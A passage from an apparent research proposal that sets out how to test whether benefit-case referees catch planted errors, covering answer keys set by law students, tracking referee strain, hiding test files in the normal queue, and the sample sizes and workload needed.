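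Someone also has to establish the right answers. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students assess each case independently and took the majority view as correct. The first two students agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. Agreement would probably be lower on whether a worker had good cause to leave her job, so a panel of experienced referees should choose the cases and drop those on which they can't agree.

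The researchers should also record which documents each referee opens and how much strain she reports. Mixing the closed files into the normal queue would keep referees from treating them as an exercise, but someone would have to remove them before any letters went out.

By the calculation in the first section, the test would need about 670 judgments in each of its four conditions, or 2,680 in total, to detect an extra 10 points of error. If one file in 20 contains a planted error or serves as its comparison, referees would have to judge 53,600 files. With half the files judged at 10 a day and half at 20, that would take about 4,000 working days, or eight weeks for 100 referees. The researchers could shorten the test by planting more errors, but referees who often find mistakes are likely to check more carefully than they would in their usual work.
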